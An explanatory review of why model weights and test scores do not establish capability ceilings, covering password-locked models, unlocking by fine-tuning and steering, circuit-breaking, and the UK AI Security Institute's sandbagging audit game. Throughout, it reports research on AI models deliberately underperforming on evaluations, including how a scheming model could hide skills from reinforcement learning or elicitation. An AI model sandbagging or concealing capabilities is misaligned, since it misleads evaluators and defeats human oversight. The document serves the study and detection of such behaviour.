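# Capability ceilings and nearby weights: why a model's weights alone do not settle what it cannot do

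## What it means to say that a model cannot do something

A capability ceiling is a claim that an AI model cannot do some task, or cannot do it above a stated level. Two examples are "this model solves fewer than half the problems in a professional hacking exam" and "this model cannot talk a novice through making a nerve agent". AI companies make such claims when they decide whether to release a model. They usually base the claims on evaluations, which are tests that give the model a set of tasks and score its answers.

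Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues (2026) point out in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* that a model's test results shift with the choice of test examples and the wording of the prompt, which makes it hard to prove with high confidence that a system cannot perform a dangerous task. Anyone with a copy of the model can also train it further, after which it is no longer the system that was tested. A claimed ceiling therefore means little unless it specifies which changes it covers.

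### Weights, prompts, scaffolds and fine-tuning

A language model is a large calculation that takes in text and scores every possible next word or word fragment. A sampling rule picks one, and the process repeats until the answer is complete. The model's weights are the numbers in this calculation that are learned in training, when a computer runs the model on many examples and repeatedly makes small adjustments to the weights to improve the output. Together with the architecture, which is the layout of the calculation, the weights determine the scores the model gives for any input.

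A prompt is the text someone gives the model. The same weights can produce quite different answers when the prompt is reworded, and adding a few solved examples often improves the answer. A scaffold is software around the model. It might call the model many times, run the code the model writes and return the error messages, keep notes between steps, or pass arithmetic to a calculator. Neither prompts nor scaffolds change the weights.

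Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model, usually on far less data than the original training, and it produces a new set of weights. Researchers use "elicitation" to mean any attempt to get a model's best performance on a task, whether by prompting, scaffolding or fine-tuning.

In *What Lies Beyond Perception*, a mathematical treatment of what evaluators can establish, Mahran (2026) notes that "the model" can mean either the bare model or the deployed system. Under the first meaning, a new prompt or a tool's reply is another input to the same model, while fine-tuning produces a different model. Under the second, changing the prompt template or the tools is enough to produce a different system. Either convention works, but readers make a mistake when they take a score measured on one deployed system as a fact about the weights. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic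 papers on AI capabilities, finds this typical of the literature, where a capability claim describes only a testing configuration unless it comes with an account of how the testers tried to elicit the ability.

### Exhibited, possessed and hidden capabilities

*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) gives useful definitions, which it calls informal. A system *exhibits* a capability if it produces high-quality responses across a set of inputs representative of the task. It *possesses* the capability if it exhibits it under some reasonable prompt. A prompt is not reasonable if it in effect supplies the capability itself. The paper's example is translating single words from French to English. A prompt that tells the model to imitate a professional translator is reasonable, but one that includes a French–English dictionary is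 not, since the model then only needs to look words up.

A capability is *hidden* from a party if some prompt elicits it but that party does not know which one. The same capability can therefore be hidden from an auditor but not from a user who found the prompt by luck. Greenblatt and colleagues deliberately built models with hidden capabilities by training them to perform well only when the prompt contained a password.

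Testers have to judge how much help a reasonable prompt may contain. Three solved examples show the model what kind of answer the tester wants, and may also teach it something. Ten pages of hints from a chemist come closer to supplying the knowledge being tested. The test inputs must also be representative, because a model can pass an exam whose answers it saw in training and then fail on new questions. Bengio and colleagues warn that many models may have trained on the benchmarks that testers use to score them.

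Greenblatt and colleagues deliberately exclude from "possession" any ability that fine-tuning could add, even one that users with access to the weights could easily train in. Their definition covers what someone could extract through an API, an interface for sending prompts to a model on the developer's servers, and what a misaligned model, one whose aims conflict with its developer's, could exploit. They do fine-tune models in their experiments, but only to find out what a model already possesses. This is a sensible choice for their question, but it means that a model can lack a capability in their sense and still gain it from one short training run, which matters to anyone about to publish the weights.

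### Three strengths of the same claim

Take the claim "this model succeeds on less than 50% of attempts at this task". Write s(w, c) for the success rate of a model with weights w in configuration c, where the configuration bundles together the prompt, the scaffold and the sampling rule. The claim can then mean any of the following, from weakest to strongest:

- **One test.** s(w, c) is below 50% for the one configuration that the tester ran.
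- **Fixed weights.** The maximum of s(w, c) over all permitted prompts and scaffolds is below 50%. This comes close to saying that the model does not possess the capability, with "permitted" in place of "reasonable".
- **A budget B.** The maximum success rate over the reachable set is below 50%. The reachable set is all the systems that permitted modifications, fine-tuning included, can produce from w within the budget. The budget is the compute, data, time, money and skill of whoever does the modifying.

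A model's success rate can vary widely depending on how it is prompted and whether it is fine-tuned. Suppose a model succeeds 20% of the time when a developer tries a plain prompt. The best permitted prompt and scaffold, if anyone found them, would raise that to 45%, and a competent engineer with two weeks and $5,000 of computing could fine-tune the model to reach 80%.

| What the ceiling covers | Highest success rate (invented) | Is "below 50%" true? |
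|---|---|---|
| The one test | 20% | Yes |
| Any permitted prompt and scaffold, same weights | 45% | Yes |
| Anything reachable within the budget | 80% | No |

On these facts, a developer who publishes "below 50%" is accurately describing the test result and what a customer could achieve by prompting and scaffolding. But the figure would badly mislead someone deciding whether to put the weights online.

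The highest rate never falls from one row to the next, as long as the budget also allows the prompts and scaffolds of the row above. How much it rises depends on the budget, B. An engineer with $50 might not raise it at all. If the engineer had as much money and data as the original developer, they could train a new model from scratch, and the starting weights would hardly matter. A ceiling on what fine-tuning can reach therefore needs to specify a budget, or it is no longer a claim about these particular weights.

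### Who relies on ceilings

Developers sometimes argue that a model is safe because it cannot do something. Before a release, many of them write a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to deploy. According to *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026), these arguments rely more and more on capability evaluations. Google DeepMind, for instance, has argued that its models are unable to scheme, meaning to pursue aims of their own without their developers' knowledge. Its case draws on tests of stealth and of situational awareness, which is a model's grasp of its own circumstances. External reviewers object in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) that the case relies almost entirely on behavioural testing and gives no argument that such testing is enough for so serious a claim. They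 note that engineers in older safety fields would support such a claim with formal analysis, operating experience and independent assessment as well as tests.

How strong a ceiling a developer needs depends on what access people will have to the model. A ceiling for fixed weights is enough for outsiders who can only send prompts, but not for a thief who copies the weights or an employee who can retrain the model. If the developer publishes the weights, only a ceiling for a budget is enough.

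Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* describes a way to get such a bound in practice. The developer hires a red team to attack the model as real adversaries would. If the red team is at least as capable as those adversaries, its best result bounds theirs. A hundred full-time contractors, for example, are probably more numerous and more skilled than all the lone-wolf terrorists who might try the same thing. The red team's labour and skill are in effect the budget B. The method is harder to apply to published weights, because fine-tuning and scaffolding techniques improve from year to year and no red team can stand in for the whole machine-learning research community. A developer who keeps the model on its own secure servers can repeat the exercise as techniques advance and withdraw the model if the results get worse, but nobody can recall published weights.

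Regulators also need to know a model's capability ceilings. In *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, Bukkapatnam and Karuturi cite the EU AI Act and leading developers' voluntary commitments among the frameworks that call for testing for dangerous capabilities before deployment. A regulator who accepts a ceiling based on one test is relying on whatever prompt the developer chose.

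Claims that a model cannot do something may have to meet the highest standard when parties want assurance about each other's systems, such as two states or two rival companies that have agreed to keep their models below some level of capability. Each side holds its own weights and can fine-tune them the day after an inspection, and each may have a reason to make its model look weak.

### Proving presence and proving absence

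A tester can refute a ceiling by finding one system within its scope that exceeds the stated level. For example, one permitted prompt that gets 60% disproves "below 50%" for those weights. To establish the ceiling, the tester would have to rule out every other prompt, scaffold and training run in scope, including those nobody has thought of yet. The best score so far is only a lower bound on the maximum. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, treat this as a basic limit of current evaluations, which can establish lower bounds on capabilities but not upper bounds. Redwood Research's method gets past this limit only by assuming that the red team is at least as good as the people it stands in for.

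Sampling error is part of the problem. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi treat the claim that a model cannot do something as a statistical test of whether k successes in n independent trials are enough to conclude that the true success rate is below some threshold. They find that several widely cited reports of missing capabilities used too few trials to support the policy claims that went with them. If the true rate is 1%, the chance of n failures in a row is 0.99 to the power n, which first drops below 5% at n = 299. Ruling out a rate of one in 100,000 by the same standard takes about 300,000 failures in a row.

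Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, asks how much a clean result should change a reader's opinion. If a model produces no harmful output on 520 prompts, the size of a well-known safety benchmark, the odds shift almost fourteenfold towards a harm rate of 0.5% over one of 1%, but only by a factor of 1.3 towards a rate of 0.05% over one of 0.1%. Failed attempts to elicit harmful output can therefore be good evidence against a given harm rate when successes would have been common at that rate.

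Running more trials of one prompt gives no information about prompts that nobody tried. Kaur stresses that a measured rate is a property of the model together with the elicitation procedure, the scoring rule and the sampling protocol. In the invented example, ten thousand runs of the plain prompt would estimate the 20% to within a percentage point but give no information about the 45% or the 80%. Kaur finds that when a rare output never appears in a benchmark, however long, this barely changes the odds that some procedure could elicit it. A reproduced success from a procedure with a 1% false-positive rate raises those odds a hundredfold.

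Some behaviour also appears only on rare inputs. If a fraction ε of test inputs triggers it, m random tests include at least one trigger with probability 1 − (1 − ε)^m, as *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (2026) sets out. If one input in a million is a trigger, ten thousand random tests have about a 1% chance of including one.

A failure may also be a case of sandbagging, which means performing below one's ability on an evaluation in a way that misleads the evaluator. Mahran proves that an evaluator who sees only behaviour cannot detect when a more capable model exactly imitates a weaker one, because their answers are identical. The theorem covers only exact imitation, which may be hard to achieve, and only the model as it stands. It leaves open what a tester could learn by changing the weights.

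A failed attempt to elicit a capability can still be evidence that the model lacks it. The strength of that evidence depends on how likely the attempt was to succeed if the capability was there. In one of Kaur's hypothetical examples, a red-teaming campaign succeeds against 90% of models with elevated risk and 10% of models with acceptable risk. One failed campaign then multiplies the odds of acceptable risk by nine. A fixed benchmark aimed at a 0.1% harm rate would need about 4,400 prompts with no harmful response to provide equally strong evidence. For a real method, experimenters have to measure the two success rates on models whose hidden capabilities they already know about.

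## Password-locked models: a capability hidden on purpose and recovered by fine-tuning

Greenblatt and colleagues built password-locked models to test elicitation methods. After locking a model, they tried to recover its good answers without the password.

### How to lock a model

The method starts from two models, one far better than the other at some task. For writing computer programs, Greenblatt and colleagues chose DeepSeek-7B-Coder, which has about seven billion weights, and Pythia-1B, which has about one billion. They then took these steps:

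1. Fine-tune DeepSeek on GPT-4's solutions to programming problems. The result is the strong policy ("policy" is the field's word for a way of choosing answers).
2. Fine-tune Pythia to imitate the strong policy. It does this badly, but it learns to attempt the problems. The result is the weak policy.
3. Have both policies answer a new set of problems.
4. Return to the original DeepSeek model and fine-tune it on both sets of answers. When the prompt contains the password, the training target is the strong policy's answer. When it does not, the target is the weak policy's answer.

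With x for a problem and p for the password, the training set in step 4 is

{(x, weak(x))} ∪ {(p + x + p, strong(x))}.

The usual password was "This problem is quite special, read it carefully!", placed before and after the problem. In 80% of the examples with weak answers, the prompt contained a wrong password, such as a remark about swordfish, so that the model would learn to respond only to the right one.

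Because the experimenters know that the capability is there, they can tell whether an elicitation method has found it. Krasheninnikov (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation*, a talk on the work, gives this as the main attraction of locked models. The score with the password is the target and the score without it is the starting point, so the success of a method is

recovered share = (score after unlocking − locked score) / (score with password − locked score).

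If a locked model scores 10% without the password, 60% with it, and 50% after fine-tuning without it, then fine-tuning has recovered 80% of the gap. The score with the password is only a reference level, because more training could take the model past it.

### What a few demonstrations recover

The simplest way to unlock a model is to fine-tune it on demonstrations, which are problems paired with good answers. Greenblatt and colleagues mostly took the answers from GPT-4 or an answer key rather than from the strong policy, because a real auditor would not know which style of answer the model could most easily produce. They used different problems for locking, unlocking and scoring.

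| Task | Problems | Capable and weaker model | Demonstrations needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing programs | 3,837 | DeepSeek-7B-Coder, Pythia-1B | Often one for most of the gap |
| Competition mathematics | 12,500 | DeepSeek-7B-Math, Pythia-1B | Often one for most of the gap |
| Explaining errors in code | 3,726 | DeepSeek-7B-Coder, Pythia-1B | A few, but the score stops short of the target |
| Multiple-choice exam (MMLU) | 15,439 | Mistral-7B, Pythia-7B | A few hundred |

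On the tasks with long answers, 512 demonstrations were not much better than four. The multiple-choice exam took many more examples, probably because the answer to a four-way question carries at most two bits of information, while a worked solution gives the model hundreds of words to learn from.

On the code critique task, the result depended heavily on the demonstrations. Greenblatt and colleagues had trained the strong policy for this task partly by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers instead of showing it examples. That policy wrote better critiques than a model trained on the reference critiques. Fine-tuning the locked model on the reference critiques left it far behind the strong policy, but fine-tuning it on the strong policy's critiques nearly closed the gap. An auditor with only the reference critiques would have underestimated the model, and adding more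 of them would not have helped.

Mediocre demonstrations had a similar effect on other tasks. When the demonstrations came from Llama-7B, an older and weaker model, the locked model scored higher than Llama-7B but often far below its own score with the password. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that this weakens evaluations such as the one in which Anthropic fine-tuned Claude 3 on demonstrations from an earlier Claude.

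Later work repeats the main result on more models. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* tests eleven password-locked models, with 1.5 billion to 32 billion weights, on grade-school science questions. Their accuracy was 77 to 98 percentage points higher with the password than without it, and fine-tuning recovered between 90% and 103% of the gap on average.

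The locked score is therefore no ceiling on what someone with the weights could get. Each of Greenblatt and colleagues' unlocking runs on the long-answer tasks took about an hour on one graphics processor. With fewer than 256 demonstrations, the model saw at most 1,024 training examples, counting repeats. The locked and unlocked models are close together in the sense that very little training turns one into the other, although their scores are far apart. (This is closeness in cost. It does not tell us how far the weights moved.)

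### Unlocking skills outside the demonstrations

An auditor may have good answers for harmless problems but not for dangerous ones. To simulate this, Greenblatt and colleagues fine-tuned locked models on 512 demonstrations from one domain and scored them on the others. They split the mathematics problems by topic and by difficulty, and the exam by subject area. They also locked a single model on both programming and mathematics and tried to unlock each skill with examples of the other.

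Unlocking a model in some domains usually unlocked it in the others. In mathematics, unlocking spread completely, while on the exam it varied with the subject. It spread even when each domain had its own password, although those locks were weaker to begin with, with a smaller gap between the scores with and without the password. Locking spread too, so models behaved as if locked on subjects that the experimenters had left out of the locking data. Examples from those subjects unlocked the models no more efficiently than examples from subjects in the locking data.

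This is encouraging for auditors, who could use safe demonstrations to reveal a dangerous skill. But Roger and Greenblatt warn in a post on the work that the result may be too optimistic. Nobody controlled how these models generalised from the new training data, whereas a deliberately underperforming model might be able to influence this to some extent. For example, it might learn to answer the demonstrated problems well but keep failing the others.

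### When nobody can supply good answers

For some tasks, people can recognise a good answer but not write one. Greenblatt and colleagues tested several reinforcement-learning methods for such tasks. In one of these, expert iteration, the model answers 640 problems, and the experimenters fine-tune it on the 64 best answers. They then repeat the cycle. After 50 rounds they had scored 32,000 answers.

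Reinforcement learning recovered most of the hidden performance on programming and code critiques. It did much worse in mathematics when the locked model was imitating Pythia-1B, which hardly ever solves a problem. Krasheninnikov reports that the same methods worked well on mathematics models trained to imitate a stronger Pythia model. Reinforcement learning failed on a model trained to produce random text without the password, because there were no good outputs to reinforce.

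Reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviour that the model sometimes produces. If a locked model gives a good answer once in a hundred attempts, 640 attempts will include about six. If it gives one in a million, 32,000 attempts have about a 3% chance of including any. Roger and Greenblatt describe how a scheming model could exploit this by giving almost no probability to behaviour that it was confident human demonstrators would never find. The practical remedy is to do a little fine-tuning on mediocre demonstrations before reinforcement learning, which often reached high scores in fewer steps than reinforcement learning alone.

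### Circuit-broken models

In *The Elicitation Game* (2025), Hofstätter and colleagues tried to build a lock that was harder to undo by adding circuit-breaking to a password-locked model. Circuit-breaking is a further round of training on the model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes between input and output. Ordinary password-locking trains the model to give different answers when the password is missing, and circuit-breaking also trains it to compute different activations.

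The study compares three ways of unlocking such models: prompting, fine-tuning and activation steering, which changes a model's activations as it runs but not its weights. On multiple-choice questions related to weapons of mass destruction, prompting could unlock both kinds of model, but steering could not. On programming problems, only fine-tuning unlocked the circuit-broken models. Hofstätter and colleagues recommend fine-tuning whenever an evaluator has the access it requires.

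*Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues, 2026) tests several methods on the models from that study. The table gives multiple-choice accuracy in percent for versions of Mistral from before ("base") and after ("instruct") its training to follow instructions. Random guessing would get about 25%.

| Method | Locked, base | Locked, instruct | Circuit-broken, base | Circuit-broken, instruct |
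|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write the start of the model's answer for it | 57 | 50 | 61 | 25 |
| Put five solved examples in the prompt | 58 | 51 | 27 | 28 |
| Fine-tune all the weights | 28 | 18 | 58 | 29 |
| Fine-tune a small set of added weights (LoRA) | 39 | 21 | 55 | 34 |
| Train adjustments to selected attention heads | 52 | 52 | 57 | 39 |

Attention heads are the parts of a model that carry information from one word to another. Niyigaba and colleagues select the heads whose links to related heads weaken most when the model underperforms, and train a small correction to the selected heads' outputs.

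In these runs, fine-tuning did much worse than prompting on the ordinary locked models, which seems to contradict the advice to prefer fine-tuning. The most likely reason is that Niyigaba and colleagues fine-tuned on too little data. Their main experiments used only four demonstrations, whereas Greenblatt and colleagues needed a few hundred on multiple-choice questions. Results from so few demonstrations also vary widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 17 percentage points for full fine-tuning of the locked base model.

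An auditor who had only fine-tuned the locked instruct model would have seen a score of at most 21%, worse than guessing, and might have concluded that the model lacked the knowledge. With five solved examples in the prompt, it scored 51%. No method was best on all four models, so an auditor should try several and report the highest score.

The failure of steering also turns out to depend on the details. Steering usually adds a fixed amount to the activations along some direction. *Reference-Grafting* instead sets the activations' position along that direction to the value it has when the model is answering honestly. If h is the list of activations, v is a direction of length one that separates honest from underperforming runs, and t is the honest value, the edit is

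h → h − (h · v)v + t v.

In one small model the locked position was about −28 and the honest one about +68. As the experimenters moved the position from the first to the second, accuracy stayed low until a little over halfway and then rose sharply, so too small a push has no effect. Setting the position to the honest value at a few well-chosen layers recovered 94% to 101% of the gap on the eleven password-locked models, about as much as fine-tuning.

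However, the comparison favors steering because the honest value came from runs with the password, which an outside auditor would not have. A version built without the password recovered only about 28% of the gap on hazardous-knowledge questions. The result shows that a steering method can undo these locks, but an auditor would still have to find a source of honest answers from the same model.

Circuit-breaking also blocked this method. On the new circuit-broken models in *Reference-Grafting*, built to the published recipe, neither the edit nor fine-tuning recovered more than 19% of the gap. The models still had the capability, since the password brought accuracy to within four points of the original model's. Hofstätter and colleagues had found that fine-tuning worked on their own circuit-broken models, and Niyigaba and colleagues got 58% from one of them. The lock on the new models may have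 been stronger, or the fine-tuning lighter. Either way, fine-tuning failed on a model that had the capability, so a failed run does not establish a ceiling.

The scoring method can also lead testers to overestimate how much capability was recovered. On one of the original circuit-broken models, the steering edit seemed to recover 89% of the gap when the experimenters checked only which answer letter the model favoured. When they let the model write freely, much of the text was incoherent, and the actual recovery was 35%. Someone who wanted usable instructions would have got much less than the multiple-choice score suggested.

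### GPT-3.5 and chess

OpenAI offered two versions of GPT-3.5, one that continues whatever text it receives (gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct) and one trained for chat (gpt-3.5-turbo). The chat version makes far more illegal chess moves, although nobody set out to hide GPT-3.5's ability to play. *When fine-tuning fails to elicit GPT-3.5's chess abilities* (2024) compares how often the two versions made illegal moves when continuing games from a large collection. The text-continuing version did so about 0.1% of the time as White and 0.25% as Black. The chat version did so about 5% of the time with the best prompt in the study and more than 25% with the worst usable prompt.

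No chat version fine-tuned on good moves was as reliable as the text-continuing model, and the results depended on how the training examples presented the game. Models trained with all the moves so far in a single block of text ended up playing much like each other, but those trained with the moves as alternating chat messages still made more illegal moves, though the change would hardly trouble a human player. The post concludes that fine-tuning with one format gives little idea of what many people trying different formats might achieve.

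This comparison is weaker evidence than a password lock provides, because nobody knows how well the chat version can play. The two versions have different weights, and the chat version may have lost some of its skill when OpenAI trained it for conversation. The gap between them was also mainly in how often they played legal moves. When the experimenters used a chess engine to rate the legal moves, they could not confidently distinguish the chat version with its best prompts from the text-continuing model.

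Fabien Roger, a co-author of the password-locking study, raised further doubts in a comment on the post. He asked how many examples and repeated runs the result was based on, and suspected that OpenAI's fine-tuning service adjusted the model too lightly. In his own experiments, too few passes over the data or a bad learning rate (the size of each adjustment) had made fine-tuning much less effective. He thought the title claimed too much. His objection to the general claim is fair, but it also illustrates why a failed run does not establish a capability ceiling, since someone else might have fine-tuned the model better.

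Willison (2024) describes experiments later that year in which the blogger Dynomight used prompting to get GPT-4o, a newer chat model, to play chess nearly as well as the text-continuing GPT-3.5. Fine-tuning had not achieved this with an older chat model. The two most helpful tricks were giving the model three examples of inputs with legal replies and having it repeat all the moves so far before choosing the next one. The conversational format had apparently been holding back a skill that a suitable prompt could recover. It is harder to tell whether fine-tuning on chess games would reveal such a skill or teach it, a distinction that *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) tries to make measurable.

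### Are artificial locks too easy to undo?

Fine-tuning may be unusually good at undoing a lock that was built by fine-tuning. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), which used password-locked models in a blind audit, cautions that their capabilities may be easier to elicit than those of models that sandbag because of their own goals or reasoning. One reason, according to Roger and Greenblatt, is that a locked model has been trained on many examples of exactly the good answers the auditor wants, so those answers are easy to recover, while a model that sandbags of its own accord might have to work them out. Good answers may also be harder to recover from models that underperform by accident, as GPT-3.5 may have done at chess.

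Some of the locks were shallow. On two of the four tasks, Greenblatt and colleagues found that fine-tuning a locked model on a few of the weak policy's *bad* answers slightly improved its score, so almost any change to the weights seems to have weakened these locks a little. The effect was too small to explain the main results.

To test the objection more directly, Greenblatt and colleagues trained small models that were locked from the start, so they had never answered well without the password. The task was to apply a sequence of simple functions to a row of four digits. Without the password, the models were trained to treat half of the 32 functions as if they did nothing. Unlocking these models took two to four times as many demonstrations as unlocking models that had learned to answer well before being locked. The number of demonstrations was still small, but the models had only 18 million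 weights and the task was a toy one.

*Reference-Grafting* tests a more natural kind of lock, with no fixed password. It uses reinforcement learning to reward a model for wrong answers whenever the prompt suggests an evaluation. When the model answered with a single letter, a steering edit recovered 99% of the gap. When it wrote out its answers freely, the edit failed on three of the four trained models unless it also damaged their fluency. Some locks of this kind are therefore harder to undo by steering, but the test does not show how well fine-tuning would have done.

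Roger and Greenblatt still expect that about a hundred ideal demonstrations would recover nearly all of a scheming model's hidden skill on a narrow task, at least for models built like today's. But they think their results for reinforcement learning could be considerably too optimistic.

The objection matters most when someone treats a failed fine-tuning run as evidence that a capability is absent. In *Reference-Grafting*, fine-tuning with enough good demonstrations unlocked all eleven ordinary password-locked models, so a failure under the same conditions would be strong evidence that a model had no lock of that kind. It would be much weaker evidence against a circuit-broken lock, or against one that nobody designed. Even if the objection is right, the locked score is still not a ceiling, because an hour of training raised it. If natural locks are harder to undo than artificial ones, auditors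 should expect more failed runs on models that do have the capability.

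## The UK AI Security Institute's sandbagging audit

Greenblatt and colleagues knew which of their models had a hidden capability, but an auditor testing an unfamiliar model doesn't know whether a low score reflects a hidden capability or a model that is just bad at the task. In December 2025 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI models, published the results of a game in which auditors had to tell these cases apart. It ran the game with the research organisation FAR.AI and an adviser from Anthropic.

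### Can models underperform on purpose?

Niyigaba and colleagues distinguish sandbagging, which means misleading an evaluator by underperforming, from ordinary failure and from refusals on safety grounds. A developer can build sandbagging into a model, as with a password lock, or it can emerge from what the model has learned. *In-Context Environments Induce Evaluation-Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes the usual worry, that a model would sandbag to avoid shutdown, limits on its deployment or training that removes the capability. Sandbagging could also happen by accident, if training meant to remove a dangerous skill only suppresses it. Some researchers also use the word for holding back on safety work such as security reviews, the subject of *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026), but the audit was about capability tests.

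Models can underperform on request, though small ones do it crudely. In *Below-Chance Blindness*, Cacioli (2026) told three small models to do badly on exam questions with ten options each. Two largely ignored the instruction. The third, Llama-3-8B, dropped from 49% to 30% in economics and from 58% to 42% in psychology, but it did so by favouring the fifth and sixth options regardless of which option was correct. On physics questions whose correct answer was the fifth option, its accuracy rose by 33 percentage points. The wording of the request also matters. *White box control at UK AISI update on sandbagging* reports that researchers at the Institute had more success with a similar Llama model when they asked it to imitate a very weak model.

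Larger models need less explicit instructions to sandbag. In 2024, van der Weij and colleagues got leading models to sandbag with prompts suggesting that high scores would have bad consequences. There is less evidence of models sandbagging on their own. Niyigaba and colleagues cite 2024 experiments by Meinke and colleagues in which models deliberately underperformed in contrived settings without being told to.

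Developers now look for sandbagging in their own tests. Anthropic had a model check 1,000 transcripts from dangerous-capability evaluations of Claude Opus 4.6 for sandbagging or refusals. *Claude Opus 4.6 system card part 2 frontier alignment*, a commentary on Anthropic's safety report, objects that this approach relies on sandbagging models sometimes admitting it in their visible reasoning, which they may stop doing when it matters most.

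### Five models and a blind team

In the Institute's game, a red team of three or four people prepared five models and chose five tests: multi-step reasoning, code completion, hacking challenges, hard science questions, and tic-tac-toe against a perfect opponent. Two of the models, Cedar and Oak, were password-locked versions of Llama-3.3-70B. Cedar underperformed broadly, while Oak underperformed only on the hacking challenges. Baobab, Maple and Yew were decoys that did not deliberately underperform. The red team could also give any of the models harmless quirks to distract the auditors.

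A sandbagger had to score at least ten percentage points higher with its password than without it on at least one test. A decoy could score no more than five points below the model it came from. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* explains that decoys needed this limit because there is no reliable way to verify that a model has lost a capability. If a decoy had scored lower, the referee could not have ruled out that it still had the skill.

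The blue team, also three or four people, received the weights and the test results. They did not know how the red team had made the models or which models it had started from. They could compare each one with Llama-3.1-8B, a small model they knew to be honest, but not with the other four. They had 160 person-hours to investigate the models without training them, then another 80 in which they could fine-tune them on up to sixteen demonstrations per test.

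To win, the blue team had to assign a sandbagging probability of at least 90% to both sandbaggers and at most 50% to all three decoys. The referee also had to find the evidence for each accusation reasonably clear. The table gives the team's overall probabilities.

| Model | Truth | Without training | With training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagging | 25% (wrong) | 96% (right) |
| Oak | Sandbagging | 93% (right) | 49% (wrong) |
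| Maple | Honest | 91% (wrong) | 49% (right) |
| Baobab | Honest | 92% (wrong) | 92% (wrong) |
| Yew | Honest | 95% (wrong) | 95% (wrong) |

The team classified one model correctly in the first phase and two in the second. After the first phase, they wrote that Cedar was "the only model that should be deployed". The team's stated probabilities are probably more extreme than their real beliefs, because the rules rewarded clearing the thresholds. Their final probability was 49% for both Maple and Oak, which counted as correct for one and incorrect for the other.

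In an earlier practice round with simpler models, the team had caught one of two sandbaggers in 40 person-hours and accused no honest model.

### What the team learned without training

The blue team relied mainly on reading transcripts and trying different prompts. They found nothing suspicious in Cedar's transcripts, but plenty in those of honest models. Yew was a copy of the trusted Llama-3.1-8B with extra layers that did nothing. The team expected a model of its apparent size to do better than the trusted one, so they took its ordinary mistakes for signs of sandbagging.

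Prompting was no more reliable for detecting sandbagging. The team tried solved examples and sixteen other prompts, including Bible passages, and looked for surprising improvements, but honest models often improved as much as sandbagging ones. One solved example raised Maple's score at tic-tac-toe from 5% to 48%. The team took this as strong evidence of sandbagging, but Maple was honest. A later comparison of all the results found no significant difference in average gain between tasks where a model was sandbagging and tasks where it was not. The only prompt that exposed sandbagging raised Oak's score on the hacking challenges by eight points.

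The team also trained probes, simple classifiers meant to detect deception from a model's activations. The probes gave consistently high readings on Cedar, and trusting them would have improved the team's verdicts somewhat. But they also gave false alarms on honest models, and the team had no good way to tell which readings were correct.

After the game, once they knew the answers, the researchers tried fuzzing, or adding random noise to the weights. They divided the best accuracy at any noise level by the accuracy without noise. This ratio averaged 1.09 on tasks where Cedar or Oak was sandbagging and 1.04 on tasks where they performed well. Because the method picks the best of many noisy scores, some gain is likely even when there is nothing to recover. Fuzzing typically doubled the scores of models that had simply been told to underperform. For Cedar and Oak, the gain depended on how far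 the score had fallen below the original Llama model's, and this pattern was much the same with or without the password. Fuzzing therefore seems to detect underperformance in general, whether or not the model is hiding anything.

### One correct demonstration

In the second phase, the blue team took one transcript of Claude Opus, a stronger model, solving a test problem that the model under investigation usually got wrong. They fine-tuned the investigated model on that transcript for up to 64 passes and kept the version that scored best on the test. They used a single example, hoping it would bring out a sandbagger's hidden abilities without teaching an honest model much.

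| Model and test | Before | After one demonstration | With password |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar, reasoning | 75% | 92% | 90% |
| Cedar, hacking | 31% | 59% | 58% |
| Cedar, science | 37% | 54% | 45% |
| Oak, hacking | 28% | 64% | 41% |
| Baobab (honest), science | 55% | 65% | – |
| Llama-3.1-8B (honest), reasoning | 61% | 71% | – |
| Baobab (honest), tic-tac-toe | 28% | 98% | – |

Training on a single demonstration restored full performance wherever a model was sandbagging. Cedar then scored above its password score on all five tests, and the team correctly changed its verdict. The team ran out of time to train Oak on the hacking challenges, so that result comes from after the game. In *Auditing games for sandbagging paper*, their informal commentary on the study, Taylor and Bloom think this kind of training might have been enough to win if the team had had more time and the other methods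 had not already misled it.

Oak gained 36 points from the demonstration but only 13 from the password. The original Llama model scored 56% on the same challenges, so the red team's training probably damaged Oak's skill as well as hiding some of it. With one demonstration, Oak scored about as well as the original model did with one (63%), so Oak's score with the password was not its ceiling either.

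Training on a different test worked only for Cedar, which sandbagged broadly. Training it on a science demonstration raised its score by 17 points on the hacking challenges and by 41 at tic-tac-toe. Training Oak on reasoning or code completion did not improve its hacking score. The blue team took this as evidence that Oak had no hidden hacking ability, and lowered their probability that it was sandbagging there from 75% to 45%. But Oak was not sandbagging on the tests they used for training, so the training had none to undo.

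Greenblatt and colleagues found that unlocking a model in one domain usually unlocked it in others. Oak is a counterexample, so an auditor who can demonstrate only harmless tasks should not rely on this effect to reveal a dangerous skill.

The team also trained the models on about 4,000 examples of complying with harmful requests. Refusals almost disappeared, but no sandbagging model improved and scores on most tests fell. Earlier studies had recovered hidden performance in this way, often with training data much closer to the test.

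### Honest models improved too

This training was a flawed detector of sandbagging because it also raised the scores of some honest models. Baobab gained ten points on the science questions, and the team still believed that it was sandbagging there. The trusted Llama-3.1-8B gained ten points on some of the reasoning problems, whether it was trained on a reasoning demonstration or a code-completion one. So improvement was not a sign of sandbagging, even on a test that the training did not cover.

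A model's score can rise after training because it was holding back, had misunderstood the format or handled its tools badly, or learned something from the demonstration. The tic-tac-toe demonstration could easily have taught a model to win, because the opponent always replied in the same way and a model could win every game by repeating the demonstrated moves. Baobab's 98% is therefore little evidence that it could already play well before training.

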